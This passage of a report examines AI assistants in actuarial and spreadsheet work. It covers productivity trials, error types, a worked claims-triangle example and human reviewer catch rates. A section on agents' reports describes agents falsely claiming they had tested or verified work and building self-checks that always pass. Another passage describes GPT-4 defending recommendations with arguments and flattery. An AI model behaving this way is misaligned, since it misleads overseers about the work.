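The slowdown was measured with tools from February to June 2025, and its true size could plausibly have been anywhere from 2% to 39%, so it should not serve as an estimate for today's assistants. The gap of about 40 percentage points between the believed and measured effects is more likely to remain relevant, because it concerns how well people judge their own speed. The participants were experts doing familiar work, yet just after finishing the tasks they were, on average, wrong about whether AI had sped them up or slowed them down.

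That is a reason for caution about the actuarial surveys, in which users named time savings as the top benefit, though some people who feel faster may be right. AI doesn't always feel fast, either. Sanchez found his second day more tiring and less enjoyable, and it was in fact slower.

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the programmers had been among the 16 in the first trial. For these ten, tasks now took 18% less time with AI, with a plausible range from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new programmers, tasks took 4% less time, with a range from 15% less to 9% more. Both ranges include no change, so these figures alone don't establish that AI saved time.

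METR considers these results unreliable and thinks the real savings were probably larger. Many programmers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI, so the keenest AI users tended to stay out of the trial. Lower pay, at $50 an hour instead of $150, probably made this worse. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One said he avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take him twenty. The trial therefore left out many of the tasks on which AI would have saved the most time.

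Other problems arose during the tasks. Some programmers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If people give up on the longest manual tasks, the remaining ones make manual work look faster than it is. Time was also harder to measure when programmers used agents, because they often worked on something else while they waited. Some said the quality of their work differed with and without AI, for example in how many tests they wrote, so the times being compared were not always for equivalent work.

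METR concludes that AI was probably speeding up these programmers more by early 2026 than a year earlier, but that its data are only very weak evidence of how much more. An insurer that tried to repeat the trial would probably run into the same difficulty, because the actuaries who gain most from AI will be the least willing to work without it.

Surveys record how much faster workers think AI makes them, which can differ from the measured effect. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and founders, how AI had changed their work. The median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. The median estimate for the value of their work was lower, at 1.4 to 2 times as much, depending on how the question was worded.

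The speed-up on a task can be much larger than the gain in useful work, because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. METR gives the example of a researcher who quickly builds an interactive dashboard that isn't very important to the project. Building it by hand would have taken days, so the speed-up is very large, but the project gains little. An actuary who uses AI to produce ten reserve breakdowns that nobody asked for gets the same kind of speed-up, and someone still has to check all ten.

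Even the lower figures may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to do so. METR looked closely at seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see public results from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's staff, who know about the 2025 trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. They may be better calibrated, or the trial may have made them too sceptical.

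*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's most recent work, a company-wide assessment which found that Anthropic is improving its language models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The result makes it harder to believe that AI still slows skilled programmers down in general. But a laboratory can also progress faster by running more experiments at once, so an insurer can't use the figure to estimate how long one reserve study will take.

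Leib advises testing AI on real actuarial tasks and counting rework, review time and errors across the full cycle. METR's experience suggests how to keep the most revealing cases in such a test. A manager could fix the list of tasks in advance, include some that nobody wants to do by hand, and randomly assign each one to be done with or without AI. The manager would need to log the reviewer's hours as well as the author's, and keep the log open long enough to include corrections made after sign-off.

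Even a time saving that passes such a test may not last in the same form. Dillon asks whether clients and managers will start to expect work sooner once a task that took half a day takes an hour. If deadlines shrink to match the drafting time, review time is the most likely to be cut.

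## What mistakes do AI assistants make in actuarial models, and why are they hard to see?

A hurried review is most likely to miss silent errors, where the calculation still runs and the result looks plausible. The invented claims triangle below, in thousands of pounds, shows how one can happen. It covers a type of insurance whose payments are complete by age 4.

| Accident year | Age 1 | Age 2 | Age 3 | Age 4 |
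|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 1,800 | 1,890 |
| 2023 | 1,100 | 1,760 | 2,112 | |
| 2024 | 1,200 | 1,680 | | |
| 2025 | 1,300 | | | |

The chain ladder method starts with development factors, which measure how much claims grow from one age to the next. For a volume-weighted factor, the actuary adds up the later column and divides by the total of the earlier one, using only the years that have reached both ages:

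- Age 1 to 2: (1,500 + 1,760 + 1,680) ÷ (1,000 + 1,100 + 1,200) = 1.497
- Age 2 to 3: (1,800 + 2,112) ÷ (1,500 + 1,760) = 1.200
- Age 3 to 4: 1,890 ÷ 1,800 = 1.050

The code then multiplies each year's latest total by its remaining factors. For 2024 the multiplier is 1.200 × 1.050 = 1.260, so the expected final cost is 1,680 × 1.260 = 2,116.8. Subtracting the 1,680 already paid leaves a reserve of 436.8. The reserves for all four years add up to 1,694.

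Now suppose an AI assistant wrote the loop that multiplies the factors together, and the loop stops one step early. This is an easy mistake in Python, where a range from 0 to 3 contains only 0, 1 and 2. The product leaves out the last factor, even though the code calculates it correctly and displays it with the others.

| Accident year | Paid so far | Correct multiplier | Correct reserve | Faulty multiplier | Faulty reserve |
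|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1,890 | 1.000 | 0.0 | 1.000 | 0.0 |
| 2023 | 2,112 | 1.050 | 105.6 | 1.000 | 0.0 |
| 2024 | 1,680 | 1.260 | 436.8 | 1.200 | 336.0 |
| 2025 | 1,300 | 1.886 | 1,152.0 | 1.796 | 1,035.3 |
| Total | 6,982 | | 1,694.4 | | 1,371.3 |

The reserve is now 1,371, which is 19% too low. Nothing crashes, and all three factors on the screen are correct. The expected final cost of the four years falls by less than 4%, from 8,676 to 8,353, so a reviewer who looks only at that total might not notice the error.

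Some natural checks would miss the error. A reviewer who recalculates the factors from the triangle would find them correct. The reserve would also equal the final cost minus the payments so far, because both figures come from the same faulty multiplication.

A reviewer can see the error by looking at each year separately. The reserve for 2023 is zero, although the displayed factor of 1.050 means its claims should still grow by 5%. The reviewer can also fill in the empty cells one at a time, which takes 2025 from 1,300 to 1,946, then 2,335, then 2,452. Doing this for every year gives the correct reserve without a running product.

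A known-answer test, which runs the code on a case whose correct result is established, works only if the case is well chosen. If claims in the test triangle have stopped growing by the last age, the last factor is 1.000, and code that leaves it out still passes. That code would then produce too low a reserve for slower claims, such as injuries.

### Kinds of mistake

A dropped factor is a coding error, but AI assistants also make other kinds of mistakes. The table gives a hypothetical reserving example of each kind.

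| Mistake | Example in reserving |
|---|---|
| Misread specification | The actuary asks for reserves after reinsurance and gets them before reinsurance |
| Missing context | The calculation includes a year that staff know a payment backlog distorted |
| Wrong jurisdiction or version of a rule | The code uses another country's discount rate, or last year's |
| Code or formula slip | The loop drops the last factor |
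| Different answers to the same prompt | A second request produces a different explanation of the reserve increase |
| Invented reference | The report cites a study of claims inflation that does not exist |

The most useful recent count of such mistakes comes from finance. *MBABench-2.0* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 AI agents on building 101 spreadsheets from scratch, for purposes such as company valuation and loan schedules. The longest would take an experienced modeller an estimated 33 hours. On tasks of medium difficulty or above, the best agent got every answer right only 59% of the time. This standard is strict, since a single wrong answer meant failing the task and one task had 130 questions.

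Poeltl and colleagues attributed 44% of the failures to misread instructions and 28% to a lack of professional judgement. Another 15% were delivery or technical failures, such as blank answer cells. Errors in building the calculation made up 11%, and the remaining 2% were implausible results that the agent did not catch.

Misreading and poor judgement caused 85% of failures among the stronger agents, which used Claude and GPT models, and 52% among the rest. Better language models seem to have removed many of the failures that are easy to notice, such as blank cells and broken formulas. Misreadings are harder to notice because a workbook built to answer the wrong question can still run without errors. The mix of failures may differ in actuarial work, but most of the marks lost on INS-ActBench also came from code that ran.

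In one task, agents forecast a company's accounts for every day over ten years and were asked how much cash had come in from shareholders. The answer was 26.4 million, but seven agents misread the question and gave the balance of shareholders' capital, 933.6 million. Both are real figures from the same accounts, so a reviewer has to reread the question to notice the mistake.

An assistant can also follow a request exactly and still be wrong because it doesn't know something that staff know. Garre, Mehta and Chen (2026) give examples in *GDP.xlsx*, such as which tab is out of date, which figure the finance department trusts, and what a company means by "ready". They tested AI on 70 requests from professionals, each with a complete workbook or data file. The best language model, Gemini 4 Argon, met every requirement in 38.3% of its attempts.

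In one of these tasks, GPT-6 Astra recommended two products that looked equally ready on the main status sheet. Only one was cleared, because a pending certification was acceptable only if a particular party was handling it. Astra's response incorrectly stated that the workbook did not identify that party, when another tab did. Such an error is especially unhelpful because it discourages the reviewer from looking.

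The low scores partly reflect the choice of tasks, since each author started from work on which AI had already failed. But the test was easier than real work in one way, because the evidence for each answer was somewhere in the file. At an insurer, the reason for ignoring a year's claims may exist only in a colleague's memory.

Poeltl and colleagues also report that agents applied the wrong national rule, using simple interest even though the task asked for the Canadian compound method. Canadian mortgages usually compound interest twice a year, so an annual rate of 6% is equivalent to 0.494% a month. Dividing 6% by twelve gives 0.500%, which looks just as sensible to anyone who doesn't know the convention. If an actuary doesn't name the method, the assistant has to guess which country's rule applies and which year's version to use.

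Some of the errors were slips. One agent modelled 45 quarterly loan payments instead of 46, omitting the last one, much as the faulty loop omitted the last factor. Another recorded a payroll tax payment as money coming in.

The closest actuarial example is the faulty death benefit logic in Nikitin and Sanchez's pension experiment. In the March bulletin of the Society of Actuaries Research Institute, they argue that "almost right" code is often more dangerous than obviously wrong code, because it can pass a first review and reach production.

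### Different answers to the same prompt

Language models can also give different answers to the same question. In the same bulletin, Jeff Heaton of the reinsurer RGA describes asking a model twice for a one-sentence summary of the life insurance concerns in a man's invented medical record. One answer mentioned that the man did not smoke and had no history of events such as heart attacks. The other left out both points and added a family history of disease, abnormal blood fats and a lack of exercise. The second summary makes him look like a worse risk, but an underwriter who saw only one of the two would have no reason to think it incomplete.

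Heaton then had a language model score how similar the two answers were, and it gave them 7 out of 10. A more precise prompt, for a ranked list of documented conditions in a fixed format, produced answers that scored 9 or 10. Heaton therefore blames the vague prompt for the differences between the first answers. That lesson is practical, but the scores don't show whether any of the answers were accurate.

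What an assistant leaves out can also vary from one response to the next. Mitch Stephenson, who works on model governance at the US mortgage company Fannie Mae, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 for actuarial sources on AI risk and governance. It listed 23 but missed a relevant paper from the American Academy of Actuaries. Given a reworded prompt, it included that paper but left out the International Actuarial Association's governance framework. Repeating a prompt at different times also changed the results. Newer language models may be more consistent, but a list of 23 sources will still look complete to anyone who doesn't know what is missing.

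### Invented references: the Deloitte Australia report

The best-documented case of invented references comes from consulting. Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte in December 2024, under a contract worth about A$440,000, to review the system behind automated penalties for welfare recipients. Deloitte's 237-page report was published in July 2025. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, found up to 20 errors in it, according to the Associated Press (2025). The errors included references to academic works that do not exist and an invented quotation from a federal court judge.

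Rudge noticed the first error because he knew the field. The report credited a law professor with a book he had never heard of, on a subject that seemed outside her expertise. Most readers would have taken it for an ordinary footnote.

Another complaint concerned a real article. A journalist's enquiry to the department said that Deloitte had got the title wrong and had cited the article to support a point about system design, although it argued against excessive conditions on welfare. A reviewer could confirm that the article exists by looking it up, but would have to read it to find that it does not support the point.

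The department later released its letters, which show that AI had a small role in writing the report. Deloitte used it to complete and format citations and to summarise a court case "for formatting purposes", and accepted that this had probably contributed to the errors. Leib, in the May bulletin of the Society of Actuaries Research Institute, would let actuaries use AI freely for similar low-risk tasks. But a tool that completes a citation can change its content as well as its layout.

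The department had agreed that Deloitte could use AI to analyse computer code. It complained that Deloitte had apologised for the errors without saying that AI had caused them, and demanded the return of the final payment of A$97,587.11. A department spokesperson later confirmed to CFO Dive that Deloitte had refunded more than A$97,000, about 22% of the contract's value.

Deloitte corrected the references and the case summary but maintained that its findings and recommendations still stood. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) needed further corrections in February 2026, seven months after it was first published. In a letter of apology, Deloitte (2025) accepted that its staff had not followed appropriate review and oversight processes. The case therefore shows that such errors can reach a published report when proper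 review is missing, but it does not show how many of them a proper review would miss.

### When the assistant reports that it tested its work

An agent often ends a job by reporting that it has finished and tested the work. *AgentSWE* (2026) compared such reports with records of what coding agents had done and found nine that the records contradicted, all claiming that the work was complete. Six of the nine came from tasks in which the agent had to create something new. In four of those six, the agent said that code worked or that it had verified it, but it had never run the final version. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, vouched for a file that differed from every version it had run.

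All 21 reports in which an agent admitted that it had failed or only partly finished were consistent with the records. This is a small sample, but it suggests that agents should be trusted more when they admit failure than when they claim success.

Agents also draw broad conclusions from narrow tests. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), 235 of the unfaithful claims (69%) overstated what the work had achieved. In 56 of these, the agent treated a finished step or a limited check as proof that the result worked. One agent passed 225 tests and reported that it was done, but it had sent the changes to the wrong place, so the person who asked for them never got them. These figures show what kinds of false claims agents make, but not how often they make them.

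According to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI both acknowledge in published assessments that their models make false claims of completion or success. Anthropic also says Claude Opus 5 can pass on claims from agents working under it without verifying them.

Even if an AI truthfully reports that its checks passed, this may mean little if the checks were weak. Poeltl and colleagues describe a workbook in which GPT-6 Astra set each forecast to the average of the past five years, then checked that it lay between the lowest and highest of those years, as an average always does. Grok 4.6 built an overall flag that showed "OK" unless a cell contained the word "FAIL". A broken check showed an error code instead, so the flag still showed "OK". In the triangle example, an agent could truthfully report that the faulty reserve equals the final cost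 minus the payments.

### How often people get spreadsheets wrong

People also make many mistakes in spreadsheets. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) combines 14 laboratory studies in which 967 people built spreadsheets alone. On average, 3.9% of the cells were wrong.

A small error rate per cell can make an error somewhere in the spreadsheet very likely. If a result depends on 100 cells, and each has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. At 3.9% per cell, it is 98%. Panko also reports that inspectors found errors in 94% of 85 spreadsheets in real use after examining them closely, usually for several days each.

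Working spreadsheets may have fewer errors per cell than those built in laboratory experiments. In *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets*, Powell, Lawson and Baker (2008) report errors in 0.8% to 1.8% of formula cells in 50 working spreadsheets, depending on what counts as an error. They then examined 25 spreadsheets from five organisations and found that many of the errors had no effect on any figure.

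Later accounts of those 25 spreadsheets differ on the totals. *Auditing spreadsheets* (2016) reports 117 confirmed errors in 14 of the spreadsheets, 70 of which changed a figure, the largest by US$100 million. *In Pursuit of Spreadsheet Excellence* (2008) reports 177 errors, 79 of which had an effect, the largest being US$110 million. Both accounts include a few very expensive errors.

The share of spreadsheets with errors, 14 out of 25, is also much lower than Panko's 94%. Commercial auditors inspected most of the spreadsheets in Panko's figure, and clients may be more likely to pay for an audit of a spreadsheet they already distrust. One of the five organisations had no errors in its five workbooks, which Powell and colleagues called "works of art". *In Pursuit of Spreadsheet Excellence* suggests that the organisation built them in an unusually disciplined way.

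Experience alone did not help much in the laboratory. Panko's earlier review, *Spreadsheet Errors* (2008), describes a comparison of undergraduates, business students with little spreadsheet experience, and business students with at least 250 hours of it. The three groups' error rates did not differ significantly. But these were students working on short exercises, and qualified actuaries who build reserving models every year may do better.

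People, like the stronger AI agents, often make mistakes that are not merely mechanical. In one experiment that Panko describes, 45% of errors were in the logic, 31% were omissions and 23% were mechanical, such as pointing to the wrong cell. Panko considers omissions especially dangerous because reviewers rarely notice them.

No published study appears to compare AI-built and hand-built actuarial models on equal terms. Nikitin and Sanchez came closest, but both versions had to pass the same tests, so the experiment compared build times rather than remaining errors. INS-ActBench tested people as well as language models, but on exam tasks and with different tools.

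Poeltl and colleagues deliberately left out a human comparison, arguing that the result would depend on the modellers' experience, how much time they had and whether anyone reviewed their work first. That is true, but an insurer could set all three to match its own practice. It could give its actuaries and an AI agent the same specification and data, then have someone count the errors without knowing who built which model.

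## How often do human reviewers catch AI mistakes?

People who review work alone usually miss a large share of the errors in it, and did so long before AI assistants existed. Researchers measure a reviewer's catch rate by seeding a spreadsheet or program with known errors and counting the share the reviewer finds. Panko reports an average catch rate of 60% from nine spreadsheet experiments with more than 1,000 participants. For individuals inspecting program code, Panko gives a range of 20% to 40%, while *Thinking is Bad* (2008) gives 40% to 60%, and lower when the inspection is rushed or goes on too long.

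One of these experiments included an actuary. Bishop and McDaid (2008), in *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction*, asked 13 professionals, mostly accountants, and 34 accounting and finance students to find and correct 42 errors seeded in a workbook. The workbook calculated payroll, office expenses and a five-year projection.

| Type of error | Number seeded | Corrected by professionals | Corrected by students |
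|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 26 | 79% | 63% |
| Data entry | 8 | 68% | 63% |
| Breach of a company rule | 4 | 85% | 65% |
| Clerical, such as spelling | 4 | 17% | 11% |
| All | 42 | 72% | 58% |

Most of the professionals considered the clerical errors irrelevant. Without those errors, their average rises to about 77%. The professionals were also faster than the students. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) describes an older experiment by Galletta and colleagues, in which qualified accountants did slightly better than business students but spreadsheet experience made no difference. Bishop and McDaid suggest that this was because the participants had rated their own expertise. Their own study included only 13 professionals, so it doesn't settle whether experience helps.

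People who looked at more cells corrected more errors, but looking at a cell was often not enough. One formula tested whether spending exceeded 7,000, although a note on the sheet gave the limit as 70,000. Nearly all the professionals visited that cell twice, yet only 38% corrected it, compared with 58% of the students. Bishop and McDaid think the professionals may have understood the formula so easily that they didn't examine it closely. Another formula referred to the wrong cell on a different sheet, and 46% of the professionals noticed the error but replaced the formula with another wrong one.

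Catch rates also vary greatly from one error to the next. Panko describes an experiment by Anderson in which experienced spreadsheet developers looked for 14 errors. Fewer than 10% of the developers found each of the three hardest errors, and none found all 14. Deliberately planted errors do not seem to be unusually hard to find. In *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010), people found 54 of the 97 errors (56%) that other people had made naturally.

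Groups catch more errors than individuals. In a 1999 experiment by Panko, individuals found 63% of the errors and groups of three found 83%, according to *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008). If the three people had missed errors independently, all three would have missed about 5% of them (0.37³), and the group would have found 95%. The actual result was lower because people tend to miss the same errors. A second or third reviewer therefore helps less than this calculation suggests, and helps least with the errors that are hardest to see.

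### Why people accept wrong output

The participants in these experiments knew they were looking for mistakes. People who use an AI assistant are often trying to finish a task, and the assistant is usually right. This creates a risk of over-reliance, also called automation bias, in which people accept a machine's output when their own check would have shown it was wrong.

The standard account of why people miss machines' mistakes is Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of research on automated systems and decision aids in fields such as aviation. People make errors of omission when they overlook a problem because the machine raised no alarm, and errors of commission when they follow a wrong recommendation. Parasuraman and Manzey attribute both mainly to limited attention. People watch a machine less closely when they have other tasks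 at the same time, as actuaries usually do at the end of a quarter. The review found these errors among both experts and novices, and in both teams and individuals. It concluded that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias.

A run of correct answers can also build too much trust. If an assistant gets 95% of its calculations right, a reviewer has about an even chance of checking 13 in a row without finding a mistake (0.95^13 = 0.51). The next calculation still has a 5% chance of being wrong.

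Checking also takes effort, and most checks find nothing. *How Do Software Professionals Evaluate AI-Generated Code?* (2026) notes that developers tend to avoid trying to understand code when their priority is to finish. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) measured how many errors a reviewer misses by stopping early, using a language model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, as the reviewer. The model checked drafts that each contained at most one wrong figure from a company's accounts. It caught a third of the planted errors when it could look up only one line of the accounts, and all of them with nine lookups. A person might do worse with the same number of lookups, since most of the professionals in Bishop and McDaid's experiment looked at the wrong spending limit without correcting it.

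### The consultants' trial

In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, the best-known experiment on over-reliance on a language model, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work with or without GPT-4. The study appeared in a peer-reviewed journal only in March 2026 (Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, 2026), but it is now mainly of historical interest because it used the first version of GPT-4, in 2023.

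Some of the consultants worked on 18 small tasks that GPT-4 could do well, such as suggesting ideas for a new shoe and writing marketing text for it. Those with AI completed 12% more tasks and worked 25% faster than those without it, and graders rated the quality of their work more than 40% higher.

The other consultants had to recommend which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. They had a spreadsheet and interview notes, and the notes contained details that changed what the figures meant. The researchers chose this task because GPT-4 was likely to get it wrong. About 84% of the consultants without AI reached the right answer, compared with 70% of those with AI and 60% of those who also received a short training in using GPT-4. The consultants with AI were again faster, and graders rated their written recommendations more highly even when the answer was wrong.

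The researchers picked a task on which GPT-4 would mislead people, so the trial can't show how often it misleads them in ordinary work. Current language models might well solve the brand problem. But the finding that polished writing made a wrong conclusion look better should still worry anyone who reviews actuarial reports.

In a later trial at the same firm, Sack, Krayer and colleagues (2024) gave more than 480 consultants data-science tasks and let half of them use GPT-4. One task, described in *GenAI Doesn't Just Increase Productivity. It Expands Capabilities*, was to find and correct errors in statistics that ChatGPT had produced. Sack and colleagues give no separate catch rate for this task, but say its results were consistent with those of the other two. When consultants cleaned data with Python code, AI raised their average score from 37% to 86% of what professional data scientists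 achieved. When they built a predictive model, those with AI were more likely to be misled than those without it.

Among the consultants with AI, those with moderate coding experience scored 10 to 20 percentage points higher than novices on all three tasks, including one that involved no code. Sack and colleagues attribute this to the coders' habit of breaking problems into checkable parts. The coders may also have known more statistics.

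### Experts checking AI output

The most direct recent measurement of how often reviewers catch AI errors comes from education. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings with planted errors. They caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 51% of the errors where the AI reported something that wasn't there, but only 40% of those where it missed something. This fits Panko's observation that reviewers rarely notice omissions.

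The experts revised 21% of their own ratings after seeing a wrong AI rating, barely more than the 17% they revised after seeing a correct one. Judging a teaching video is less clear-cut than checking a formula, so the 44% may be too low for spreadsheets. But actuaries also review judgements, such as whether to leave an unusual year out of a claims triangle.

People can check a result less closely just because they believe it came from AI. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave education experts identical student work with a deliberately wrong score, and attributed the score to either a person or AI. The participants, more than 1,300 teachers in Greece according to Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*, were more likely to let an unfairly harsh score stand when they thought AI had given it. The scores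 were the same in both groups, so the difference must come from the label.

Medicine has the most evidence, and its results vary widely. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions alone and then with a language model. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and helpful changes outnumbered harmful ones by nearly five to one. The physicians resisted 92% of the wrong answers that came without a supporting citation but only 35% of those that came with one.

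Pathologists in another trial rarely made errors by following the AI. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that they saw a wrong AI prediction in 120 of 5,264 assisted diagnoses, and that adopting it did clear harm in 12 (10%) of those cases. They may have got some of the other 108 cases wrong without any influence from the AI. They could also check each prediction against the tissue image at once, whereas a reviewer who receives only a finished reserve can't immediately check it against the evidence.

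Some experts make the opposite mistake and ignore AI that is right. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average, because the radiologists gave them too little weight. Gies Business (2026) describes experiments in which auditors discounted good AI-supported advice when they felt their own AI skills were inadequate. A warning to distrust AI could make this worse, so a firm that issues one should also count how often its reviewers reject correct AI work.

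There is much less evidence on spreadsheets built with a language model. In *TableTalk* (2025), people built spreadsheets with one of two AI tools and did very little testing, and evaluators later found formula errors in work from both tools. This suggests that many people don't check formulas unless someone asks them to, though the experiment did not measure what share of errors they caught. Holmstrom and Peters have proposed two experiments on how automating work with AI affects auditors' judgement on a later task (*How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors' Motivation and Judgment Quality?*). No published experiment appears to have tested whether qualified actuaries catch errors planted in an AI-built model.

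### When people and AI do worse together

A person who reviews AI output may make the final result less accurate than the AI's own answer. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the largest summary of this evidence, a meta-analysis that pools 370 comparisons from 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by a fairly small 0.23 standard deviations.

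Combining people with AI tended to beat either alone when people were better than the AI, but adding a person tended to make the result worse when the AI was better. Combinations also did relatively well at creating content, such as text, and worse at making decisions. Most of these experiments predate current assistants, and many used simple classification systems, so the average of 0.23 is weak evidence about reserving with an agent in 2026.

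The catch rates from *EduPanel* can illustrate why this pattern occurs. Suppose an AI gets 90 of 100 decisions right. A reviewer catches and corrects 44% of the ten mistakes, which adds 4.4 right answers. The reviewer also replaces 10% of the 90 correct decisions with wrong ones, which removes nine. The final score is 85.4, compared with 90 without review. At these rates, review improves the result only if the AI is right less than about 81% of the time.

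In actuarial work, a false alarm usually wastes time rather than reducing accuracy, because the actuary investigates and finds that the figure was right. Accuracy falls in this example because the reviewer acts on doubts without investigating them. False alarms still take up hours that the reviewer could have spent on real errors, and they make up a larger share of all alarms as the AI improves. If the AI in the example were right 99% of the time, the reviewer would raise more than 20 false alarms for every real error found.

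### Attempts to reduce over-reliance

One approach is to show people where the output is likely to be wrong. Fortune (2024) describes an experiment in which 140 research professionals at the consulting firm Accenture used ChatGPT's output to write two executive summaries. One group saw likely errors and omissions highlighted in the text, a second also saw the correct parts highlighted, and a third saw no highlighting.

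MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* reports that people who saw no highlighting missed 31% more errors than those who did in the first summary, and 10% more in the second. The difference was much larger for omissions. According to *With Generative AI, Overconfidence Is a Vice*, people found 17% of omissions without highlighting, 54% when only likely errors and omissions were highlighted, and 48% when correct parts were highlighted as well. Highlighting only likely errors and omissions did not slow people down much, and MIT Sloan describes it as the best balance of accuracy and time.

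These gains are probably close to the most that highlighting can achieve, because the tool was hypothetical and the researchers decided what to mark. A real tool would have to find the errors itself, and people might pay less attention to anything it left unmarked. Even with the marks, participants missed nearly half of the omissions.

Another approach is to ask reviewers for their own answer before showing them the AI's. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues that compared using AI as the first opinion with using it as the second. Doctors made better diagnoses both ways than with conventional resources, but neither way proved better than the AI alone. An actuary who builds a full reserve estimate before opening the AI's version also saves no time, though a rough estimate might take only an hour.

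Explanations seem to help less than one might expect. *AI Consilium* also describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and adding visual explanations did not remove the harm. In the trial with 46 physicians, the physicians accepted 77% of the right advice they would otherwise have missed when it came with a supporting citation, compared with 34% when it did not. However, they also accepted far more of the wrong advice when it had a citation. A citation is useful as a check only if the reviewer reads the source.

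Asking the assistant to justify its answer can backfire. *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* (Walsh) describes a study that analysed 4,339 prompts 72 of the Boston consultants sent to GPT-4. When consultants questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 often produced more statistics and arguments for it, and later apologies and flattery, without changing the conclusion. The study concerns a 2023 language model and doesn't show how many people gave in. Its advice to check facts outside the chat is still sensible, because an answer from the same conversation isn't independent evidence.

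### What changes for an actuary who signs

Almost all of these people spent minutes or hours on unfamiliar material, and few had anything to lose by being wrong. A qualified actuary may have days and know the business well. The actuary can also compare the reserve with last year's and with a rougher estimate, which participants in the spreadsheet experiments could not do. These comparisons are good for detecting large errors, even when nobody has found the faulty formula, but much less useful for detecting errors that were already there last year.

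Even several days may be too little time to review a large model. In Panko's 1999 experiment, students took about 45 minutes to inspect a spreadsheet with only about 20 different formulas, and individuals still missed 37% of the errors. At that pace, one person would need 75 hours to inspect a workbook with 2,000 different formulas. Professionals read faster, but an actuary who has to approve several AI-built models in a week will probably inspect only part of each.

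Having to sign the work gives an actuary a strong reason to be careful, but none of these experiments measures how much that raises the catch rate. Deloitte also had its reputation at stake in Australia, but invented references still reached the client. Accounting Today's *84% of execs trust AI is accurate* describes a survey in which 26% of respondents said that AI errors had reached their board or an external audience. That figure counts people who knew of at least one such error, so it isn't a catch rate, and it leaves out errors that nobody has noticed yet.

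A reasonable first guess is that a lone reviewer reading formulas catches 60% to 80% of mistakes, with the upper end for experienced reviewers and simple workbooks. The rate is probably lower for misread instructions and missing context, which may not show in the formulas.

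## How should the review of AI-built models be organised?

An AI assistant can build an actuarial model in minutes, but reviewing it properly can take days. In *A human in the loop* (November 2026), Tom Durkin, who heads insurance consulting at the UK firm LCP, asks how human oversight can still work when that happens. Durkin is optimistic about AI, but he argues that a reviewer who has to check everything faces an impossible workload, while one who merely approves AI recommendations becomes a rubber stamp.

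A simple formula shows why volume matters:

escaped errors = number of pieces × error rate × (1 − catch rate)

A piece is anything that needs review, such as a new actuarial model or a change to an existing one. The error rate is the share of pieces that contain an error, counting at most one error per piece. An escaped error is one that remains after review.

Suppose an assistant makes 100 changes, 10 of them contain a mistake, and the reviewer catches 60% of the mistakes. Four mistakes get through. A second reviewer who also catches 60%, independently of the first, would reduce that to 1.6 on average.

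If the volume triples and the same reviewer, in a hurry, catches only 40% of the errors, the reviewer will miss 18 out of 30, 4.5 times as many as before. Even if a better assistant halved the error rate to 5%, the reviewer would miss nine. To get back to four missed errors at the original error rate, the reviewer would have to catch 87% of them. The 60% catch rate is at the low end of what lone reviewers achieve in spreadsheet experiments, but the 40% is only an assumption about the effect of haste.

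Something similar may already be happening in software. Liu and Young, in *Insights*, cite an industry benchmark that counted pull requests, which are proposed changes that colleagues review before adding them to shared code. Pull requests per developer rose by about 20% in a year and incidents per pull request rose by 23.5%, which together imply about 48% more incidents per developer. The benchmark doesn't show that AI caused the increase, or whether it came from worse code or worse review.

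### Durkin's proposals

Durkin would match the amount of review to the risk. A firm should ask how reliable the output has to be, what happens if it is wrong, how easily anyone would notice, and how widely people will use it. An internal report needs less checking than a pricing model used in live decisions.

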